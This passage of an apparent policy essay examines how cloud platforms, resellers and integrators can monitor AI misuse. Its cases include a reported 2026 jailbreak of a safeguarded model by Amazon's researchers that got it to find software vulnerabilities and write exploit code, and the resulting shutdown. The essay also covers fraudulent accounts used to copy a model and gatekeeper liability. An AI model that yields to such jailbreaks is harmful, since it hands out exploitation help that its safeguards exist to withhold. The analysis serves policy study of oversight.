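A more tempting option is to make the detector less sensitive. Suppose this catches only 60% of malicious accounts but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. Another is to keep the sensitive setting and have an AI model check each flag first, at 10 cents per check. Suppose the model passes 95% of the flagged malicious accounts and 5% of the flagged honest ones to human reviewers.

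| Approach | Malicious accounts found | Honest accounts that people review | Cost of review | Platform's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detector, people review every flag | 90 | 9,999 | $202,000 | −$112,000 | $698,000 |
| Stricter detector, people review every flag | 60 | 1,000 | $21,000 | $39,000 | $579,000 |
| Sensitive detector, AI model sorts the flags first | About 86 | 500 | $13,000 | $73,000 | $842,000 |

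If the platform had only the two options without AI sorting, it would choose the stricter detector and let another 30 malicious accounts through. A manager with a fixed review budget would probably choose the same setting.

AI sorting does much better here. Microsoft already works in roughly this order, with automated review by default and human review as needed. But the example assumes that the AI model can correct the detector's mistakes. If both misread the same kinds of request, far more honest accounts would reach the reviewers, or more malicious ones would be missed.

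Anthropic's new scheme shifts the work of checking alerts to the organizations that receive them. A bank that receives alerts about its own accounts can probably check each one faster than an outsider could, because it knows its staff and what they are working on.

Knowing the customers also makes monitoring cheaper. If the platform could confirm that 900,000 of its accounts were harmless, the original detector would raise only 999 false alarms among the rest. Human review would then cost about $22,000, and the platform would gain $68,000 even without AI sorting. This would not work for stolen accounts, because they belong to customers who have passed the check.

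### A reseller's account

When an AI developer sells through another firm, one company may know who the customer is while the other knows what the customer does. This separation is mild for Claude on Foundry. Microsoft bills the customer but passes their contact details and volume of use to Anthropic, so Anthropic can connect a suspicious prompt to a named customer.

Some customers don't like this arrangement. InfoQ noted that flagged content can leave Azure even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, won't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handle data.

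With an ordinary reseller, the platform may never learn the buyers' names. It sees one account with many buyers' traffic mixed together. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the account's registered address, which may be the reseller's. If the reseller doesn't reply, AWS can suspend the account, but then every other buyer loses service too. The reseller could drop only the abusive buyer, but it may not have seen the prompts, and it earns money from that buyer. The two firms have to share what they know to stop one abusive buyer without hurting the others.

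In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which US rules barred from export to China. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, and the journalists found the deal in a public tender document.

This may have been legal. The export rules covered shipping the chips but not renting out time on them, and AWS said it complied with US law. It is also unclear whether AWS knew who the final customer was. Still, reporters using public documents identified a user of restricted chips, and there is no public sign that the provider's own checks had done so.

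Monitoring the volume of use would hardly have helped, because Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the university's purchase was less than $30,000. To catch it, AWS would have needed the name of the reseller's customer, which proposed customer-identification rules are meant to give providers.

Identity checks can also fail on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's behaviour. Anthropic said the companies trained their own models on answers from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies should not have had accounts.

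The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not much for a business. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking at patterns across accounts, which supports its argument for storing data. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't easily check whether it blamed the right ones. Even if it was wrong about who ran the accounts, thousands of customers had got past its checks under false pretences.

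Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to investigate, because the copying threatened its own business. The case shows that a firm with access to the traffic can uncover a large, organised campaign. It is weaker evidence that a platform would search as hard for a campaign that harmed only third parties.

### An integrator's project

An integrator sees far fewer customers than a platform does, but it sees what the AI is for and what happens to each answer.

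An AI system can cause harm even when each of its parts looks fine separately. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies all this as a mental-health crisis. Another model then writes a response to the crisis, and the system files a formal report about him, turning a passing complaint into a high-priority case.

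The outside service saw a worrying set of messages, and the firm hosting the last model saw a request for help with a crisis, so neither would have had much reason to object. An integrator testing the whole chatbot could follow the message from start to finish and see that the result was absurd.

Neumann and Singh add that typically nobody can see all the components and how they interact. An integrator, for example, usually can't see how an outside service decides what counts as a crisis. When the integrator finds a bad result, it may have to try several changes before it knows which component caused it.

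Integrators have the most influence before launch. They can refuse the job, limit which records the chatbot may use, or insist on a human decision before the system files a report. AWS advises firms that build on Bedrock to consider adding their own checks for problematic content, users or patterns, and to watch for changes in how people use the application.

Those checks can use information that the platform lacks. The chatbot's software may record whether a patient or a doctor is asking, while the platform sees only the hospital's account. Comparing the chatbot's records with the platform's bill could also expose the thief from the start of this section. If the chatbot sent 20,000 requests in a month and the hospital paid for 60,000, somebody else is probably using the key.

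False alarms are easier to manage at this scale. Suppose, again for illustration, that the hospital's chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 20 of them. A detector with the same error rates as the platform's would flag 18 of those 20, along with about 200 harmless conversations. At two minutes each, a nurse could read them all in a little over seven hours. The hospital also has a better reason than the platform to pay for that time, because the patients are its own.

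But an integrator that has handed over the system may not hear when the hospital's staff change the chatbot's instructions or the developer replaces the model with a new version. Even if it learned of a problem, it would usually have to persuade the hospital to act, since the hospital controls the account. A duty of confidentiality to the hospital may also make it harder to warn anyone else. To keep monitoring the system, the integrator needs a client willing to pay for a maintenance contract that includes access to the records.

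## What they have done when safety and revenue conflicted

Few public cases show what an intermediary does when safety could cost it money. The best documented is from June 2026, when Amazon told the US government about a weakness in an Anthropic model it was selling. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. The other cases involve the Pentagon, an Israeli military unit, a report for the Australian government and a set of security tests that went wrong.

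### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had extra safeguards to block that kind of work. Amazon told customers in its Bedrock launch notice that these were "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use".

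Within two days, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of the model's safeguards. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by the model's developer, Anthropic, the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon had a lot to lose if Fable got into trouble. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had also committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Most of that gain probably reflects Anthropic's latest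 funding round, which valued the company at $965 billion shortly before the trouble began.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models worried him, not just Anthropic's.

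This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the warning sound almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, with Amazon calling officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since there may have been several calls. It is also unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

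There is good evidence that Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the US government. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites a person familiar with the matter who said Jassy was among the tech leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon was the "trusted partner" the government credited with the discovery. Amazon has not denied this or explained its reasons. Its spokesperson said only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon doesn't share the details.

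### The shutdown

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic didn't take them down. Just after 5 p.m., it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed the government's permission before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff, could use either model.

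Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. With better identity checks, it might have kept serving some US customers, but many companies would still have had to find out which of their staff were foreign nationals. In advice published by the National Law Review, a law firm called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm advised clients to look for Fable inside sales tools and other software, and to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to it through another platform.

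Amazon's warning was probably not the only cause. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, Herrera and Nolan reported. Someone had also published a claimed jailbreak on X on 10 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*). The administration already distrusted Anthropic, partly because the company had given Mythos to a foreign telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

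Most of what the two sides say about that week comes from unnamed people, and they disagree on nearly everything that matters.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up parts of Mythos that threatened national security | It revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
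| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | At first it said the issue wasn't real and it would do nothing | It never refused to resolve the issue |

The second and third rows draw mainly on Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). On the third row, the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model.

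In its statement that night, Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would block almost all new frontier models, because every model's safeguards have gaps. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

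The technical evidence favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

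### The return of access

Officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, about 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as possible, so these resellers may have waited a little longer than Anthropic did.

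By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

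The most useful result for intermediaries may be a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

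By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon reported would score low on the first two. If Amazon had been able to attach an agreed score to its report, officials might still have acted, but they would have had more than the word "jailbreak" to base their decision on.

The episode could discourage future reports. A platform that finds a flaw now knows that it may lose the product from its own catalogue for weeks if it tells the government. It could instead tell only the developer, or look less hard for flaws. An agreed scale would make honest reporting less risky for the platform, since a minor finding would be less likely to lead to a shutdown.

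### What the warning says about Amazon's motives

Amazon's conduct is good evidence that a cloud provider will not always protect a developer it has invested in. Amazon tested a partner's model and, within days of the launch, told the partner and then the government what it had found. It thus carried out two of the safety tasks open to intermediaries, passing on information and reporting incidents.

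It is weaker evidence that Amazon knowingly gave up money for safety. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls. If he thought he was passing on a routine concern, he may not have expected Amazon to lose any money.

Amazon also had selfish reasons to speak up. It runs computers for a vast number of companies, so a tool that makes hacking easier directly threatens its business and customers, and it would bear an unusually large share of the harm. Amazon also sells its own models and wants good relations with an administration that was already angry with Anthropic. None of the reporting shows that either consideration influenced Jassy, but outsiders can't rule them out, which is the critics' point about conflicts of interest.

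Amazon chooses which models appear on Bedrock, so it could instead have paused sales of Fable while Anthropic looked into the problem. No account of that week describes it doing so. Perhaps the researchers didn't think the flaw was serious enough, though that would make it odd that the chief executive took it to the treasury secretary. Or perhaps Amazon preferred to let the government decide, which has real advantages, since a regulator has no competing product to sell. But Anthropic had at most two days to deal with the finding before Jassy raised it with officials, and the customers who lost service had no say.

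Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon has stayed out of the negotiations since the warning. An Amazon engineer told them that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

### When the Pentagon objected to a restriction

In the Fable case, an intermediary thought a model might be too loosely controlled. A few months earlier, the firms offering Claude had to decide what to do when a very large customer complained that Anthropic's controls on its models were too strict.

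Anthropic's usage policy forbids domestic surveillance, and in 2025 the company turned down requests from contractors who wanted to use Claude for some of their work with federal law-enforcement agencies. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that this caused problems for the contractors because, in some cases, Claude on AWS's government cloud was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. As intermediaries, the contractors were asking for a looser rule on a customer's behalf, which is roughly the opposite of taking on a safety role.

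In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using Claude to control autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of people in the United States. When talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label no US business had received before. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude on Pentagon work.

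The cloud providers stood to lose Claude sales if they dropped the model, and the goodwill of the Pentagon, a huge customer, if they seemed to defend it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said in March that customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to put the designation on hold. Lockheed Martin, which gets most of its revenue from defence contracts, said it would follow the government's direction and expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single model supplier.

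Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still pending when Lutnick lifted the export controls at the end of June. The cloud providers kept offering Claude throughout. Amazon launched Fable 5 on Bedrock about three months after the designation, and Anthropic's list for restoring access included all three platforms.

Most of this is predictable from how these companies make their money. A cloud provider that dropped Claude would have upset thousands of commercial customers to please one government customer, while a defence contractor that kept using it for Pentagon work would have put its main income at risk. Anthropic had set the restriction, so the cloud providers could continue selling Claude without taking a position on autonomous weapons. They could also sell the Pentagon another developer's model.

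Microsoft's court brief is harder to explain by short-term revenue, because it publicly opposed a department that buys a lot of Microsoft's products. But Microsoft also had an interest in the precedent, because a government that could blacklist one American supplier over contract terms might later do the same to another.

The dispute therefore shows that intermediaries will keep offering a model whose developer insists on safety limits, at least when most of their customers don't mind those limits. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would impose such limits themselves.

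### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft enforced a limit of its own in 2025. That May, it said reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. On 6 August, the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls.

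Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Enforcing them meant losing some business from the unit and perhaps straining the rest of Microsoft's relationship with Israel's defence ministry. Ignoring the report would also have hurt the company, because employees had been protesting for months about its work for the Israeli military and some investors were asking questions.

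Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

Smith said Microsoft had reached this decision without looking at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. The case bears on the privacy objection to safety roles because it shows that a provider can sometimes enforce a rule on how customers use its service without opening their files. This worked because journalists had already told Microsoft what to look for. Without that, Microsoft could not have known from a large storage bill whether the files were phone calls or satellite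 images.

The effect on the people whose calls were recorded may have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article and planned to use AWS instead. If it did, Microsoft gave up revenue to a competitor while the surveillance continued. A provider that expects this result has less reason to refuse a customer, although it may still not want to be involved in the work.

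### Deloitte's refund

The integrators' cases involve much less money. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The federal employment department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

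It isn't clear who at Deloitte knew what before publication. The firm certainly knew how its staff had produced the report, and the original version didn't mention AI. The price of the job was already agreed, so Deloitte saved money by not paying staff to check every reference, and at first it lost no money by skipping the check.

After Rudge's criticisms reached the press, Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model running on the department's own Azure account. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

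Losing part of one fee is a small penalty for a firm of Deloitte's size, and the firm was planning to use AI much more widely. On the day that news of the refund spread, Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make Claude available to its more than 470,000 staff worldwide. The bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. The case also gave other consultancies a reason to start checking footnotes and clients a reason to ask about AI before signing.

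The case also fits the earlier argument about who notices a fault. The client accepted the report and the cloud platform ran the model, but neither caught the errors. An outside expert who had no contract with anyone involved caught them, and could do so because the report was public. The same errors in a confidential report might have gone unnoticed for years, or influenced a decision.

### Meta and Irregular

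In 2026 Meta blamed Irregular, an outside partner involved in its AI evaluations, for a misconfiguration in tests that led to security breaches. If Meta was right, the case is stronger evidence about Irregular's competence than about its motives, because someone who doesn't know that a setting is wrong hasn't chosen revenue over safety. Irregular might still have chosen to spend too little on checking.

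A company that tests models has a lot to lose from a mistake like this, because it has only a few possible clients among the big developers and all of them will hear about it. This gives it a strong incentive to be careful, but also an incentive to keep quiet about a mistake nobody else has noticed.

Meta had its own reason to blame a contractor, and doing so doesn't settle who should have checked the contractor's work. A developer that hires someone to run dangerous tests can ask beforehand for proof that the test environment is sealed. If neither firm checks, responsibility is diffused as it was with the hospital's chatbot, but the models are much more capable.

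### Cases that never become public

Amazon's warning shows that an investor can report a flaw in its partner's product, and Microsoft's decision that a cloud provider can cut off a government customer. Two well-publicised cases are not enough to establish how often intermediaries act this way.

Publicly reported cases could make cloud providers look either more or less careful than they are. Suppose providers face 1,000 conflicts between safety and revenue in a year and put safety first in 900. If 1% of those 900 cases and 10% of the other 100 become public, the press will report 9 cases where providers put safety first and 10 where they put revenue first. Providers will seem to put revenue first about half the time, although they did so in only 10% of conflicts.

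Suppose providers face 1,000 conflicts between safety and revenue, and put safety first in 100 of them. If they announce half of those refusals, and 2% of the 900 failures leak out, the public will hear of 50 refusals and 18 failures, and the providers will look much better than they are.

Nobody knows which example is more typical. A provider that turns away a suspicious customer has little reason to say so, and the customer has even less. When a provider ignores a warning sign, the only people who know may be the ones who made the decision. Most of the known cases became public because of journalists, a researcher or the government. Outsiders are least likely to hear about cases without outside pressure, so the known cases don't show that intermediaries act only under pressure.

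Comparing one firm's behaviour at two times avoids some of this problem. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of harm. By September, after the Guardian's report, it had found enough in its own records to cut off services. The comparison is imperfect because the two reviews addressed somewhat different questions, but it suggests that the company already had the information and that outside pressure changed how hard it looked.

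Better evidence would have to come from the firms. Each platform could publish how many accounts it suspended in a year, how many models it declined to list or withdrew on safety grounds, and how many of those decisions its own staff initiated. It would also need to count the warnings it investigated and dismissed, because a list of refusals alone would omit every case in which it chose revenue over safety.

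## What happened when other middlemen were made responsible

Microsoft found the evidence in its own records only after journalists had told it what to look for. Intermediaries might look harder all the time under steady pressure from courts or regulators, which other industries have faced for decades. The usual legal tool is gatekeeper liability, which holds a third party responsible for a wrong that it could have prevented by withholding its service. The standard example is an accountant who approves a fraudulent company's books.

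Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when this kind of liability makes sense, and gave four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whichever other suppliers they could turn to.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

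All four conditions have to hold at once, which is demanding. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), an essay on corporate fraud, adds that gatekeeper liability must also deter wrongdoing at lower cost than alternatives such as heavier penalties on the wrongdoers.

It is fairly easy to argue that AI meets the first two conditions, since some misuse is serious and much of the harm falls on outsiders. The main doubts are whether customers would go elsewhere and whether a middleman can tell good customers from bad ones.

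### Immunity for websites, and its partial removal

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites broad immunity for what their users post. Courts generally can't treat a site as the publisher of that material, even after someone has complained about it. The law also protects sites that remove material in good faith, so a site can moderate heavily or hardly at all without much legal risk. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

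Many sites with this protection still remove a lot of legal material because advertisers and users want them to. Backpage, the largest US site for commercial sex advertisements, didn't have advertisers who wanted material removed. Its revenue was $135 million in 2015, and a Senate investigation found that it had knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficked children.

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed the immunity of sites that knowingly support sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. The threat of liability alone was enough to change what mainstream companies did. Craigslist closed its personals section two days after the Senate vote, and Reddit shut several forums. Both companies cited the new law, according to Daily Dot. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Justice Department had brought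 only one case under the new criminal provision, and that nobody had won damages under it by March 2021.

Whether the threat reduced trafficking is much less clear. Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, compared 153 US cities before and after Craigslist's closure and the government's seizure of Backpage two weeks later. If the closures mattered, crime should have changed most in the cities that had used the two sites most, but the researchers found no effect on trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, gives two of the estimates, a 2.5% fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7% rise in prostitution arrests, neither statistically significant.

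The advertisements had mostly moved to other sites. Within six months, those sites had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as the two closed sites had lost, and about three-quarters of that gain went to sites outside US jurisdiction. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2010, when Craigslist dropped its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general and its users moved to Backpage.

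The comparison between cities would miss any change that was the same everywhere, though, such as a surviving site tightening its rules nationwide. Some sites did this, according to *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues. The draft also reports that prices for the youngest group of people on a review site rose by 7% to 17% relative to prices for older people, which could mean that fewer minors were being sold. But the site listed nobody as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor, and prices can also rise because selling has become riskier.

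The law also had drawbacks. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), a study led by sex workers, describes people who lost the online tools they had used to keep themselves safe. GAO found that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence after the sites moved abroad. It also cautioned that nobody can separate the effect of FOSTA from that of the Backpage seizure, because they happened five days apart.

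FOSTA met two of Kraakman's four conditions, because it addressed a serious wrong and at least one gatekeeper was profiting from that wrong. It failed the other two. Advertisers could move to foreign sites, and even a conscientious site would have struggled to identify trafficking, because the advertisements rarely, if ever, show signs of force.

### Copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives an online service a safe harbour, or protection from liability, only if it has a policy of cutting off repeat infringers and applies it reasonably. A site that stores users' material must also take down allegedly infringing material when the copyright owner sends a valid notice. This largely solves the problem of detection, because copyright owners search for infringements themselves.

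Notice-and-takedown rules encourage sites to remove too much, because ignoring a valid notice risks a lawsuit, while removing something lawful usually risks only an annoyed user. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) collects studies of the problem. In one from 2004, researchers posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch internet providers and then sent false complaints about it. Seven of the ten took it down. In a smaller test with a chapter of John Stuart Mill, a British provider removed the text without question, while an American one first asked for a formal statement under penalty of perjury. Two providers are too few to generalize from, but the American rules at least exposed a false complainant to a penalty.

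The largest study of takedown notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017), found that a surprisingly high share were of questionable validity. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* gives the share as 28% and reports that Google was acting on 97.5% of the requests it received. If both figures describe the same requests, at least a quarter of all requests were questionable but Google acted on them anyway.

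Critics think the study exaggerates the problem. According to a post on a University of Akron blog, most of the "questionable" notices weren't so questionable, and only 4.2% of the notices surveyed, about 77, clearly named the wrong work. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of the notices went to Google, so they may not represent what other companies receive. Both objections are reasonable. A badly drafted notice can still be about a pirated film, so the share of lawful material removed was probably well below 28%.

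Appeals catch some of the mistakes. In a 2020 French government survey, 58% of people whose uploads had been blocked challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a stronger remedy in an experiment. Users paid a deposit to take a removal to an outside arbiter, and the platform refunded the deposit if they won. This made wrongful removal expensive for the platform, and the number of correct decisions rose.

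It is less clear how much piracy the system prevents. The research that Zeng and colleagues review suggests that closing a few big piracy sites mostly moves the traffic elsewhere, but disrupting many at once turns some users into paying customers.

A safe harbour is attractive only to companies that would otherwise risk liability, and in March 2026 the US Supreme Court removed much of that risk. Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices alleging copyright infringement by its subscribers. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability because a provider that knows about infringement is liable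 only if it also induces it or offers a service tailored to it.

Two justices agreed with the result but warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply with the safe-harbour rules. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), also expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringements. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), thinks most providers will keep complying for the extra protection. The next few years should show whether they do, and will be a better test of how liability affects behaviour than most, since the law changed abruptly while the technology stayed much the same.

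The European Union relies more on inspection. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor grades compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports came out in late 2024 and included some negative grades, so the auditors weren't approving everything their clients did. But the grades measure only whether a platform followed the law, not whether users came to less harm. A company that chooses and pays its auditor also has some influence over how hard the auditor looks.

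### Amazon and its sellers

An American shop that sells a defective product is often liable for any resulting injuries, even if the shop did nothing wrong. Amazon has long argued that this rule doesn't apply to it for products that other companies sell through its website. According to Consumer Reports, Amazon has made versions of this argument in dozens of lawsuits, with mixed results.

In the best-known case, Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from an overseas seller. The battery exploded and burned her badly, and the seller didn't appear in court. In August 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable because it had stored the battery, taken her money and shipped the product in its own packaging. In June 2021 the Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about a toddler who had swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon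 had stored and shipped the remote too, but had never owned it.

Soon afterwards, in August 2021, Amazon promised to pay valid claims of up to $1,000 for injuries or damage caused by products that other companies sold on its site, at no cost to the seller. It also told sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry liability insurance. Since 2023 a federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, has required marketplaces to verify the identity, bank account and tax number of high-volume sellers.

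The timing suggests that liability played a part, but doesn't prove it. Between the Bolger decision and the new policy, Amazon lost another California case, and in July 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sued it. Amazon may also have wanted to reassure shoppers. Amazon changed its rules nationwide rather than only in California, so the split between California and Texas doesn't provide a good natural experiment. Researchers could still compare injury rates for products that Amazon ships with those for products that sellers ship themselves, since courts have held Amazon liable mostly for the first group.

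The CPSC case shows more clearly what pressure adds, because Amazon had already taken some of the needed steps. The agency had alerted it to dangerous products, including carbon monoxide detectors that didn't work. Amazon stopped selling them and refunded buyers but refused to take part in a formal recall, according to Legal Examiner's *Amazon Held Accountable for Dangerous Products*. The agency complained that Amazon's emails to customers had the subject line "Important safety notice about your past Amazon order" and said only that the products "may fail" to meet safety standards.

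In July 2024 the CPSC ruled that Amazon was legally a "distributor" of these products, more than 400,000 by the agency's count, and so was responsible for recalling them. A final order in January 2025 required Amazon to warn buyers again and give refunds as an incentive to destroy the products (CPSC, *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, 2025). ConsumerAffairs reported that Amazon also had to file monthly progress reports for five years. Amazon replied that three years earlier it had told customers to stop using the products and given them refunds.

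Amazon gave the refunds after a regulator's warning but without an order. It took a lawsuit to get blunt wording and a public record of progress. A refund costs Amazon a known sum and keeps the customer happy, while the word "recall" may frighten other customers.

Amazon sued in March 2025, arguing that the agency should have written a general rule instead of pursuing one company (Amazon, 2025). It also asked the court to declare it a "third-party logistics provider" (National Law Review, 2025), which would put it in roughly the same position as a delivery firm.

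By Kraakman's conditions, Amazon is a good candidate for liability. An overseas seller with a made-up name has little to fear from a lawsuit, so direct penalties don't work well. Most sellers would lose a lot of business by leaving Amazon, so they will accept its checks. Amazon can ask for an insurance certificate or a test report without examining every hairdryer itself.

A middleman can also respond by banning a whole category of products. In 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle claims that it had let people sell pill presses, which can be used to make counterfeit drugs, without the identity checks and records that federal law requires. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* predicts that other marketplaces will ban the machines to avoid the burden of compliance, leaving the trade to overseas sites that US regulators can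 hardly reach. That outcome may be acceptable for a machine with few honest buyers.

### Cutting off payments

An illicit online pharmacy can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but it needs weeks to find a new bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) therefore studied whether pressure on banks could put such sellers out of business.

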